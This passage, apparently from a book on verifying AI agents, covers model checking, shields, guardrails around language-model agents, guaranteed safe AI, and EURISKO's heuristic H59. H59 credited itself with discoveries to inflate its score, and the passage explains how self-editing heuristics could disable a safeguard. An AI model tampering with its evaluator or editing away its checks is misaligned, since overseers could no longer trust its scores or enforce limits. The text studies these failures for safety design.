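4. Cover the names of those actions and read their preconditions and effects. Then ask someone who knows the real equipment what else happens when the action runs.
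5. Forbid the most worrying step and run the planner again. If it finds another plan, compare the costs. If it finds none, consider whether a person could do something that the model doesn't include.
6. Approve this exact plan for this starting state, and have the executor stop if the state turns out to be different or an action fails. A new plan needs a new review.

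## Proving and enforcing limits on behaviour

Replaying a plan tests only one sequence of actions. An agent that runs for months will make plans that nobody has time to review, while other people and programs change the same files. Model checking tests every possible run of a system. The model checker starts from the initial state, takes each step that could come next, and continues from every new state until it finds no new states. As it does this, it tests whether a stated property holds.

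### Every run of a four-line program

Suppose the disk agent follows a fixed program:

```
1  archive the paper
2  if the paper is on tape, go to 3; otherwise go back to 1
3  delete the paper from the disk
4  stop
```

An agent checks that there is a copy of a paper on tape before deleting the original from disk. A colleague sometimes wipes the tape, but first makes sure the original is still on the disk. Both seem careful. The property to test is that a copy of the paper always exists somewhere.

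A state consists of the line the agent has reached and the places where the paper is. There are 16 combinations, of which the model checker can reach seven. In one of the seven, no copy is left, so the checker prints a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps leading to that state:

```
line 1, on disk            the agent archives the paper
line 2, on disk and tape   the agent finds the copy on tape
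line 3, on disk and tape   the colleague wipes the tape
line 3, on disk            the agent deletes the paper
line 4, no copy left
```

An ordinary test would reveal this only if the colleague happened to wipe the tape between the check and the deletion. The programmer can fix it by making lines 2 and 3 a single step that nothing can interrupt, known as a critical section. The checker can then reach only four states, and a copy exists in each.

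Other properties concern what must happen eventually. In temporal logic, □p means that p is true from now on, and ◇p means that p is true now or at some later time. The repaired program still violates ◇`low_use`. The counterexample is a loop, since the colleague can wipe the tape after every archiving and keep the agent repeating lines 1 and 2 forever. The programmer can accept this possibility or add the assumption that the colleague eventually stops.

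### Remote Agent

NASA's Remote Agent was a symbolic, goal-seeking system that controlled the space probe Deep Space 1 in May 1999. Its planner turned mission goals into tasks, an executive sent commands to carry them out, and a third component diagnosed faults and suggested recoveries. Two years earlier, a team at NASA's Ames Research Center had examined part of the executive with a model checker called SPIN, as Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

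That part kept tasks from interfering with each other. One task might try to turn a camera on while another tried to turn it off, so each had to lock a condition, such as the camera being on, before bringing it about. A background process compared the locks with a database of the spacecraft's current state. If a locked condition failed, this process had to stop the tasks that relied on it. The team tested two properties:

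- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- □(`property_broken` → ◇`tasks_informed`). Whenever a locked condition fails, the tasks that depend on it eventually find out and stop.

To test a formula like the second one, SPIN builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate it, then executes the automaton in step with the program. If the automaton accepts no run of the program, the formula holds. SPIN typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in 20 seconds or less.

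The analysis found five faults. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The programmers said they would probably not have found the errors otherwise. In one counterexample, the background process finds everything in order and no new events, so it prepares to go to sleep. Just before it does, a condition fails and the warning signal arrives, but the process goes to sleep without detecting it. As in the tape example, something changes between a check and the action that depends on it, and the team suggested the same repair, a critical section.

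Building the model took twelve person-weeks, while checking it took about a week. The team reduced roughly 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model, deciding informally which details to omit. All the faults they found in the model were also in the Lisp program. Finding no faults in the model would have been weaker evidence about the program, because simplifying a program can remove faults along with the details.

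On 17 May 1999 Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft, and by the next morning it had achieved 70% of its objectives. Then, according to SpaceDaily, it failed to shut down the ion engine as expected. Two of the executive's processes were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. One had checked for new signals, found none and gone to sleep, but a signal had arrived in between. SPIN had found the same kind of error in another part of the program in 1997.

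The spacecraft was unharmed, and ground controllers could disable Remote Agent with a single command. On the Friday the team ran a new six-hour scenario that completed the remaining objectives. They had also written a fix for the deadlock but did not send it, because they had not tested it enough and thought the problem was very unlikely to recur.

Ordinary testing had missed the fault because it depended on rare timing. The journalist John McHale quotes team member Muscettola as saying that they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the fault. Model checking missed it because nobody had applied the method to that code, which the programmers wrote after the 1997 analysis ended. That analysis was also meant to evaluate model checking, not to approve the software for flight.

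After the failure, the Ames team tested whether model checking could have found the fault. They received the source code and knew only that the problem involved communication between the planner and the executive. Over a weekend, some of them read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, while others modelled the key part in Java. Their tool, Java PathFinder, translated the model for SPIN, which found the deadlock. The team had already recognised the pattern from 1997, so their success was partly due to memory.

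The deadlock in Remote Agent came from ordinary coordination between processes, not from its goals or rules. Any concurrent program can have such a fault. The deadlock shows that an agent with a correct goal and a correct plan can still fail because of the software that executes the plan.

### What an agent chooses, given its beliefs

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues later used Java PathFinder as the basis for tools that verify belief-desire-intention agents. Such an agent stores its beliefs about the world, its goals, and the plans it has committed to, which are its intentions. Its rules determine which plan it adopts for a given goal and set of beliefs.

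No proof about a program can establish that a robot will never hit anybody, since that depends on sensors, motors and other people. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues therefore prove properties of the agent's choices. For the disk agent, a suitable property would be

□(chooses `delete(paper)` → believes `on_tape(paper)`).

The model checker supplies every possible combination of reports instead of simulating the tape drive or the network that reports on it. Ten yes-or-no reports give 1,024 combinations at each step. If the property holds in all the resulting runs, the agent will never choose to delete the paper while believing that there is no copy on tape. They took a similar approach to verifying the robot that kept others out of a virtual hole.

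A proof about symbols cannot guarantee that the agent's beliefs are true. But if the agent deletes the only copy because of a false report, investigators will know to examine the report rather than the decision rules. A language model has no explicit list of beliefs for a checker to vary, so this kind of proof is an advantage of symbolic agents.

### Shields

A proof that covers all of an agent's choices requires decision rules that a checker can explore. If a neural network makes the choices, a shield can restrict them instead. Marra and colleagues point out that a shield enforces a limit, whereas rewards and penalties encourage an agent to comply but let it weigh compliance against other things. A shield can also enforce the limit during training, so the agent doesn't have to cause accidents to learn from them.

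A shield has to look further ahead than the next state, because an agent can be safe now and already unable to avoid an accident. The designer therefore computes the states from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely. Let S be the set of all states and U the unsafe ones. Start with W₀ = S \ U and repeat:

Wₖ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wₖ : some action in s has all its possible outcomes in Wₖ}.

Each round removes the states in which every action might lead out of the set. If there are finitely many states, a round eventually removes nothing, and the remaining set W is the answer. In each state in W, the shield allows only actions whose possible outcomes all lie in W, and there is always at least one such action.

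Suppose a robot drives along a corridor that ends at a staircase. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step it can brake by 1, keep its speed or accelerate by 1, and then it moves forward at the new speed. It falls if it moves past the last cell.

Round 1 removes the states in which even braking carries the robot over the edge, which are speed 2 with no free cells ahead and speed 3 with fewer than two. Round 2 removes speed 3 with two free cells, because braking would leave the robot at speed 2 with none. Round 3 removes nothing, so the robot needs at least one free cell at speed 2, at least three at speed 3, and none at lower speeds.

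The table shows what the shield does when the robot is moving at speed 2 and has five free cells ahead.

| Action | New speed | Free cells left | Free cells needed | Shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | 1 | 4 | 0 | allows it |
| Keep speed | 2 | 3 | 1 | allows it |
| Accelerate | 3 | 2 | 3 | blocks it |

A rule that checked only the next step would allow the robot to accelerate, because the robot would still be two cells from the edge afterwards. But from there it would fall even if it braked at every step.

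*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to planners that must keep certain conditions false throughout a plan. The planner learns during its search which states inevitably lead to a forbidden condition, so it can abandon them early. In a large experiment, this and related techniques often worked better than discarding only the states where the condition was already true.

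The guarantee depends on which outcomes the designer treats as possible. A robot may fall on a wet floor if its designer assumed that the brakes always work. If the designer instead assumes that they might fail whenever they are used, no moving state is safe, so the shield keeps the robot standing still. A useful shield for such a robot has to use probabilities, for instance by keeping the chance of a fall below one in a million. Marra and colleagues note that such uncertainty may require probabilistic guarantees, and that looking further ahead can make the computation much harder.

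The shield also needs to know the state. Suppose the robot's camera misjudges the distance to the stairs with a probability of 1% at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one misreading in 500 steps is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993,

or about 99%. Most misreadings would do no harm, because the robot would be far from the stairs or would underestimate the distance. But a shield that is correct for every state can allow a fatal action if it receives the wrong state. To keep the chance of any misreading in 500 steps below 1%, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 50,000.

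A safety margin helps with small errors. If the shield requires one extra free cell, overestimating the distance by one cell is harmless. A second sensor also helps if the shield always uses the shorter of the two distances. With independent errors of 1% each, both sensors would be wrong at the same step about once in 10,000 steps, which lowers the chance of this happening in 500 steps to about 5%. But real errors are often not independent. For example, glare can affect two cameras at once. Extra readings don't help with a reasoning shortcut, because the network will make the same mistake each time.

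### Rules around a language model

A software agent that works through a fixed set of tools avoids part of this problem, because a database can show exactly whether a passenger has taken a flight. Hong and colleagues examined the policies for three such agents (an airline agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records) and found 126 requirements on the agents' behavior. Symbolic guardrails could enforce 93 of them, or 74%.

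Simple checks were enough for 88 of those 93 requirements. For example, ordinary code can verify that a ticket belongs to the customer before the agent cancels it. Other simple guardrails require the user to confirm an action on screen, reject output in the wrong format, or replace the model's summary of a transaction with a fixed template. The other five requirements needed more complex methods, such as temporal logic to block all other tools until the user has logged in.

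The share ranged from 17 out of 18 requirements for the car to 34 out of 57 for medical records. A language model wrote the medical policy, so the medical figure may not reflect what a hospital would ask for. Ten of the 34 medical rules needed facts the researchers didn't have, such as the correct dosage units for each medicine.

They then ran the agents with the policy in the prompt, both with and without guardrails. The table gives the share of runs that broke an enforceable rule without guardrails, and the share of tasks the agent completed at the first attempt.

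| Agent | Model | Runs with a violation, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, guardrails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With guardrails, violations of these rules necessarily fell to zero, because the same checks that counted violations in one condition blocked them in the other. Task success is more informative, and it rose in every case, though the gains for the airline agent were small enough to be due to chance. A blocked call returns an error message with the reason, which the researchers suggest helps the agent find a permitted way to finish. The check for irreversible actions in POLAR often lowered scores, perhaps because it also blocked actions that no policy forbade.

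Giving the model narrower tools also helped. When the medical agent had to compose its own web requests, 39% of runs broke a rule, compared with 23% when it had eight specific tools. When simulated users tried to talk the agent into breaking a rule, those rates rose to 78% and 62%. GPT-5 is now an old model, and newer ones probably break fewer rules.

A guardrail can give the wrong result if the facts it compares are wrong. A check that a ticket belongs to the customer should therefore get the customer's identity from the login system, not from the language model.

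The 33 requirements that simple rules could not enforce fall into four groups. Some concern manner, such as keeping a neutral tone. Others forbid the agent from inventing information, which such rules cannot detect in free text. A third group requires the agent to follow steps in a conversation, such as asking for a customer's details before asking about the trip. The rest depend on common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but people can ask in many ways.

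Developers can sometimes replace such a requirement with one that code can check. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation", but this would frustrate a customer who asked for their money back. Splitting a conversation between several agents, each responsible for one stage, can enforce the order of steps without changing what the rule means.

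All of this requires written rules. Of 80 safety and security benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 49 gave the agent no safety instructions, and only seven stated verifiable requirements. Five of the seven had rules that covered all of the agent's tasks. All five were for agents with a narrow job, and none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules. It is much easier to list what an airline agent must not do than to do the same for an agent with a browser and a command line.

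Developers can also model-check the guardrails. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Akarlar, 2025) describes an agent that sets prices and advertising budgets in a simulated online shop. A rule layer adjusts each proposal that breaks a limit, for example by reducing a 60% price increase to the maximum of 50%. A model checker explored 7.6 million distinct states over 52 simulated weeks and found no violations. It tried only four price changes and six advertising budgets, but the price limits hold for every proposal because the last steps of the adjustment force the result to lie between a minimum and a maximum.

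With the rule layer alone, the agent stayed within the limits but earned only 43% to 87% as much as a version that could also forecast how its decisions would affect profit and customers' trust.

Some aims need both a written record and a model's judgment. *LLM Agentic System Safety Requires Hybrid Alignment*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, gives the example of not helping anyone produce weapons. A neural network can recognise that a combination of facts is dangerous, but it has no access to what the system has revealed in earlier sessions. A symbolic memory can keep that record but can't judge whether the facts are dangerous together. The whole system can therefore be unsafe even when each part works correctly.

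The paper proposes training the network to consult the record and designing the record to show what the network needs. For example, if an agent must not reveal a planned merger, ordinary code can log everything the agent tells each customer and block each new answer until the model has compared it with the log. This guarantees that the comparison happens, but not that the model's verdict is right.

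### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending such guarantees to powerful AI systems and their effects on the outside world. They call the approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

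Model checking has the same structure, but it models a program instead of the world. The proposal is more ambitious because its world model has to cover physical processes, people and uncertainty. The guarantee would also be quantitative, such as an upper limit on how much more likely a harmful outcome is if the AI acts than if it does nothing.

Nobody could list all the states of a power grid, so the proof has to take another form. The corridor robot shows how this can work. Let d be the number of free cells ahead and v the speed, and define

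h = d − v(v − 1)/2.

If h is not negative, neither is d, so the robot has not fallen. Braking replaces v with v − 1 and d with d − (v − 1), which leaves h unchanged, and a stationary robot can stay where it is. So some action always keeps h from becoming negative, and a robot that takes only such actions will never fall, at any speed and in a corridor of any length. The formula is a certificate that may be hard to find, but anyone can check it in a few lines, even if an untrusted AI found it.

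The main objection concerns the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, no one could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says a proof about biology might require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The speaker welcomes formally verified software tools but does not think they can replace other work on AI safety.

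Defenders of formal methods accept that few engineers use them today, but expect AI to make mathematical work much easier and more powerful attackers to make it more necessary. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a program that extracted the method a neural network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it as Python code. A formal tool then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. The speaker would make it illegal to release artificial general intelligence without quantitative limits on its risk, as is already the case with medicines.

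AI systems now prove major theorems, which supports the reply about easier mathematics but doesn't resolve the objection. The addition example needs no model of the physical world because addition has an exact definition. A better prover can't supply missing facts about cells or people.

A world model doesn't have to be complete if it is cautious. The corridor robot doesn't need a theory of friction if its designer knows the longest distance it could take to stop. This works because the robot can still move under that cautious estimate. But a cautious model of what a stranger might do with biological advice would rule out almost all such advice, just as the robot with unreliable brakes could never start.

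### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the best-known programme based on these ideas, with a budget of £59 million. Its original aims were to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". The programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027, but its plan has changed a great deal.

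In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for developing specialised AI that could use the programme's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA redirected the money to the tools, an open-source kit for writing models, specifications and proofs.

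ARIA then moved its applications work towards cybersecurity and dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems, though existing projects continued, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, writes in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* that the programme changed course partly because international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and that it would concentrate on making society more resilient. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA now funds eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

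ARIA is also accepting more proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs. Funded teams will work in eight-week cycles, and ARIA will have a separate team attack each verified system. Innovate UK Business Connect lists 30 November 2026 as the date when autumn applicants will learn whether they succeeded.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modelling the physical world. Even so, the programme has moved towards the area where the objections are weakest. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. People designed the data formats and the rules for handling them, so a specification can describe them exactly. An American military research programme also provides a good precedent, as its verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers,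 including on a manned helicopter.

The programme still includes physical systems. Ammann describes a possible design with a main controller, a monitor and a simpler backup controller. The monitor would raise an alarm if incoming observations did not match the world model. This design partly answers the objection, because a detectable error in the world model need not lead to disaster if the backup can take over in time.

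Ammann also acknowledges in the thesis that as AI produces more proofs, more depends on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people still have to read. Part of the programme therefore aims to help people do this, for instance by showing them unusual cases that a specification allows. A small group of engineers can probably judge whether those cases are acceptable for a firewall, but a power grid serves millions of people who may disagree about how much risk to accept. The programme also funds research on settling such disagreements.

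## Letting the agent change its own rules

All the limits described so far, such as shields, work only if the agent can't rewrite them. An ordinary planner's goal and constraints stay fixed, but an agent meant to improve its own rules must be able to change them. The best-known early example of such an agent is EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford from 1976 until the early 1980s.

### Rules stored as editable data

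EURISKO grew out of AM, a program that started from set theory and rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers by following a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that after about 200 discoveries, the share of AM's new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to below 10%. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets did not suit numbers, and that the program should look for new heuristics as well as new concepts.

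Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes a program that stored everything as units, which are records with named slots. One unit described the energy gun, a weapon in a war game. Its Worth slot, on a scale from 0 to 1000, started at 500 and fell to 100 because cheap armor could stop the guns in simulated battles, and ships that relied on them kept losing.

A heuristic was also a unit, which in early versions consisted of two large blocks of code, one for its conditions and one for its actions. Automatic changes to these blocks almost always produced something useless. Lenat gradually split them into dozens of slots, such as a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant, a slower test to confirm that it was, and the tasks it should propose. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce useful heuristics. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* acknowledges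 that learning heuristics was still much harder than expected.

One of EURISKO's heuristics, H12, had often succeeded, and another was to generalise anything that often succeeds. EURISKO therefore copied H12 and replaced AND with OR in its quick test. The copy's quick test passed much more often than H12's, but the copy was actually relevant no more often, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in a condition and one against changing the main connective in any slot. It followed each of these only some of the time, recorded the results, and eventually kept two.

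Lenat's *Starting EURISKO*, a log from March 1981, shows how EURISKO used Worth. When heuristic H1 proposed a task, the task's priority was the average of H1's Worth and the Worth of the unit to work on. Another heuristic deleted concepts that had led to a lot of garbage, once their Worth was 175 or less. A heuristic with a high Worth therefore had more influence and lasted longer.

Many of the changes in the log were also undirected. H1 looked for more specialised versions of things that occasionally gave good results but mostly gave bad ones. H1 itself fit this pattern, so the program began to make variants of it, often choosing the slot to change at random. One variant had a few words missing from its description, and another differed only in its Worth, which was 291 instead of 705.

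### The heuristic that took credit

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO made, H59, quickly reached nearly the highest possible Worth, 999. Lenat was excited but could not see why it scored so well. He monitored it carefully and found that whenever the program made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers; according to Johnson, it did nothing useful.

EURISKO didn't need any notion of cheating to produce H59, which Johnson describes as having in effect learned to cheat. In one step of the 1981 log, EURISKO changed a name inside the code that H1 uses to propose tasks, and the resulting variant credits those tasks to a different heuristic, H1-2. Lenat does not explain how H59 arose, but a similar random edit to code that records discoverers could have produced it. The scoring system would then have favored H59, because it rewarded whatever collected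 credit.

A rule against heuristics entering their own names would not have been a reliable safeguard in EURISKO, because other heuristics could have edited or deleted it like any other unit. Moving the check into the program's code would not have helped, because the heuristics had full access to the code as well. A random change might eventually have disabled the check, and any heuristic that gained undeserved credit as a result would have been more likely to survive. The rule would also have been too narrow, since two heuristics could have entered each other's names.

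Lenat eventually put a small amount of EURISKO's code on a protected level that the rest of the system could not modify. This was a retreat from the original design, in which nearly everything was explicit and open to editing. *Overview of EURISKO* (Greiner, 1981) presents that openness as the program's main advance over AM, although users still made almost all the significant changes.

Lenat does not list what the protected level contained, but the case of H59 suggests that protecting the formula for Worth would not have been enough. H59 did not have to alter the formula, because it could falsify the records that the formula used. The protected code should therefore also fill in the slot for discoverers' names, based on which heuristic was actually running, and no heuristic should be able to write to that slot. Because the program can't improve the protected code, people have to get it right.

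Another bug arose during what Lenat calls an ill-advised experiment, when EURISKO produced a heuristic according to which all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and luckily it was among the first that EURISKO deleted. If it had been last, EURISKO would have deleted all the other machine-made heuristics first. Protected scoring would not have prevented this. The program had to be able to delete heuristics, so the remedy would be a backup, or a limit on how many it may delete before a person checks.

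### Loopholes in a war game

EURISKO's most famous success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a game where players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships and then fight. Lenat described the game to the program in 146 units. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated about 10,000 battles between them, and turned the results into design rules. Every morning Lenat removed heuristics that seemed wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the result and the program 40%.

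In July 1981 the fleet won a tournament in San Mateo, California. Lenat wrote that this made EURISKO the top-ranked player in the United States. But *Note to Self* (2025), a hobby-blog post, lists three national tournaments that year, each with a different winner, and no play-off.

Most players entered about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, including 75 slow, heavily armored ones with many small weapons. Some of its features made sense only under the rules of the game. Most of the ships carried a single laser just to absorb damage, because of the way the game assigned hits. The fleet also included tiny ships that were practically impossible to hit. If the battle went badly, one of these could hold the line while the rest withdrew for repairs, and then the battle would start again. The other finalist surrendered without fighting when Lenat explained this to him.

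The crews were another example. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough. A crew of exactly 99 would have dropped to 10.

It is unclear which fleet these ships belonged to. *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet* (Munn, Clark and colleagues) quotes a listing of the 1981 fleet in which the main class has a crew of 131 and none of the crews listed is 101. The design may come from the 1982 fleet, which *Note to Self* could not find.

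Lenat called such discoveries unrealistic loopholes and was happy with them, because the aim was to win the tournament, not to learn about real warfare. He thought EURISKO benefited from its lack of common sense, since human designers kept to what works in real life. Kenneth Hagler, a player in the exchange that Munn and colleagues took part in, pointed out that the fleet would be vulnerable in a longer war because none of its ships could travel between stars without external fuel tanks. An enemy could shoot off the tanks, withdraw, and wait 30 days for the fleet to run out of fuel.

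The organisers changed the rules for 1982, for instance by banning repairs during battle. According to Lenat, this removed most of the old loopholes but opened new ones, and EURISKO won again with a fleet that was mostly fast and unarmored. The organisers then asked him not to come back.

The crew design and H59 both got good results in ways nobody had intended, but the first is a case of gaming the task and the second is a case of tampering with the evaluator. Repeating the evaluation with a fresh copy of the evaluator and its records shows the difference. A ship with 101 people still survives its first crew hit, whereas H59 would lose its Worth as soon as somebody recalculated it from an accurate list of discoverers. By the same test, the DeepSeek proofs that relied on Lean's `apply?` bug were gaming, because an untouched copy of that version of Lean would accept them again.

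The two failures need different remedies. A protected level would not have stopped EURISKO from exploiting the crew rule, because the fleet obeyed the rules of the game, and better game rules would not have prevented the problem with H59. Whether gaming is a problem also depends on what people want. Gaming the rules suited Lenat but would have been dangerous for a navy that planned to build the ships. Tampering is bad for everyone who relies on the score, because a high score no longer means that the product is good at anything.

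The tournament also gave Lenat an independent check on his battle simulator. A fleet that depended on a mistake in the simulator might have beaten every rival on his own computer, but it would not have had that advantage in San Mateo.

### What people can now check

For about forty years, outsiders could not check most of this, because Lenat did not share EURISKO's source code and later said he had not kept a copy. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the code in late 2023 in SAILDART, a public archive of old Stanford files. Lenat's files there had been password-protected until he died that year. Another programmer, seveno4, got the code to run with almost no changes. seveno4's *EURISKO* explains how to run it in a few steps in Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the Lisp system Lenat used.

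Anyone can now read how the program assigns credit and watch its heuristics edit each other. They could also add a safeguard against self-crediting, leave the program free to edit it, and see how long it lasts. The history of H59 is harder to confirm. A new run will make different random choices, the recovered version may not be the one that produced H59, and Lenat's daily interventions are not in the code. The Traveller work took 1,300 hours on a machine of the time and would be a small job today, but a new run could at most show that such results are plausible.

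### Changing only what is proved safe

EURISKO kept a change if the results looked good. A more cautious agent would change itself only after proving that the change is safe. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design of this kind, the Gödel machine, in 2003. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) shows that such an agent has trouble approving even a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

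Suppose the disk agent takes an action a only if it can prove Safe(a) in a formal system T, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference. It considers replacing itself with a successor that follows the same principle but finds proofs faster. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because it doesn't know what they will be. It knows only that T will prove each of them safe. Let Prov(φ) mean that T proves φ. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove

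Prov(Safe(a)) → Safe(a), for every action a.

This seems harmless, since an agent that acts on proofs in T apparently trusts them already. But in 1955 Martin Löb proved the following theorem, which holds for any such system that includes basic arithmetic:

If T proves Prov(φ) → φ, then T proves φ.

Let φ be "it is safe to delete the only copy of the paper". If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T also proves φ. The same applies to every other action. An agent that trusts every proof in its own system T would therefore prove that every action is safe, so its proofs could not distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones.

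The theorem's proof uses a sentence K that is equivalent to "if T proves K, then φ". Kurt Gödel's work shows how to construct such sentences. It also needs three facts about provability:

- (a) If T proves X, then T proves Prov(X).
- (b) T proves that Prov(X → Y) and Prov(X) together imply Prov(Y).
- (c) T proves Prov(X) → Prov(Prov(X)).

If T proves line 1, it proves all the others:

```
 1. Prov(φ) → φ                            assumption
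 2. K ↔ (Prov(K) → φ)                      construction of K
 3. Prov(K) → Prov(Prov(K) → φ)            from 2, by (a) and (b)
 4. Prov(K) → (Prov(Prov(K)) → Prov(φ))    from 3, by (b)
 5. Prov(K) → Prov(Prov(K))                by (c)
 6. Prov(K) → Prov(φ)                      from 4 and 5
 7. Prov(K) → φ                            from 6 and 1
 8. K                                      from 7 and 2
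 9. Prov(K)                                from 8, by (a)
10. φ                                      from 7 and 9
```

A stronger system can still prove that a weaker one is trustworthy. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, but not one that uses T₅. Each version can therefore prove less than the one before, even though the agent rewrites itself in order to improve, and after five replacements it reaches T₀. Starting with a stronger system allows more replacements, but the sequence still ends.

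### Ways around the obstacle

Benja Fallenstein proposed one way out, which replaces full trust with a countdown. The agent tries to prove "no harm in the next k steps", where T has a symbol for the number k but can't prove its value. Under an extra axiom, if k is greater than 0 and T proves a statement about k, that statement is also true of k − 1. The successor also uses T and acts only if T proves that no harm will follow for k steps, so the agent can conclude that no harm will follow for k − 1 steps. Building the successor adds one harmless step, for a total of k, so the agent can approve a successor as strong as itself.

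This works for avoiding harm but not for delegating a task. If the goal is to archive the paper within k steps, the agent has to prove that its plan works for every value of k, including 0, so it can't leave the archiving to its successor.

Delegation causes trouble even if an agent somehow fully trusts itself. Suppose it has to archive the paper eventually, but may postpone this if it can prove that the paper will still get archived. It reasons that tomorrow's version will either archive the paper or postpone only with a valid proof, so the paper will get archived and it can postpone today. It reasons the same way every day, and the paper never gets archived. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

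Other proposals use probabilities. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues proved that a system can have accurate beliefs about its own probabilities, to within an arbitrarily small margin of error, but they gave no way to compute such a system. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, can be computed in principle. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns over time to trust its own later judgments. But it is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees apply to the long run, not to any particular decision to rewrite the agent.

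A simpler solution resembles Lenat's protected level. People choose the checker, the definition of Safe and T, and the agent may change anything else. Before a rewrite, it only has to prove that every later action will still go through the same checker. This is a statement about the code, so the agent does not have to prove that T is trustworthy. The people who chose T are responsible for that judgment. However, any mistake in the protected part stays there until people correct it, and people have found mistakes even in Lean's kernel, which is a small, carefully written checker.

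### Agents that rely on evidence

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own proofs, not how confident an agent may reasonably be. Mathematicians trust ordinary arithmetic without having proved its consistency from within, partly because nobody has found a contradiction in it. An agent can likewise accept a new version of itself because it did well in tests. EURISKO worked roughly this way, and so would a hybrid agent that tests each change to its rules. The theorem doesn't prevent such agents from improving themselves.

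But evidence leaves some risk at each step, and small risks add up, as they did for the corridor robot's camera. If each rewrite independently has a 99.9% chance of preserving the agent's goal, the chance that the goal survives 1,000 rewrites is about 37%. A proof would avoid this risk if its assumptions were true. An agent without a proof needs tests that can detect a changed goal after many rewrites, and it must not be able to edit those tests or their results. It also helps to compare each new version with the original as well as with the one before it, because small changes can add up to a large one.

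Explicit rules make this protection easier. A designer can let the agent rewrite its search heuristics while keeping the goal, the constraints and the scoring records in files the agent can read but not change. A neural network usually has no separate set of weights for its goal that a designer could lock. Reading the rules is still slow, as Lenat found with H59, and he looked closely at that heuristic only because its Worth was so high. He might have missed a harmful heuristic with an average Worth.

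## Keeping the rules right in use: the record of expert systems

EURISKO was unusual in rewriting its own rules. In most other rule-based systems, people had to update the rules whenever the relevant medicine, products or law changed. The record of these systems goes back about fifty years, much further than that of language-model agents, and includes failures whose causes outsiders later worked out.

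### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with physicians on ten patients with infectious meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The task was to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis.

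MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student) each prescribed treatment for ten patients, working from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program. An earlier trial had not hidden this, which made its encouraging results hard to interpret.

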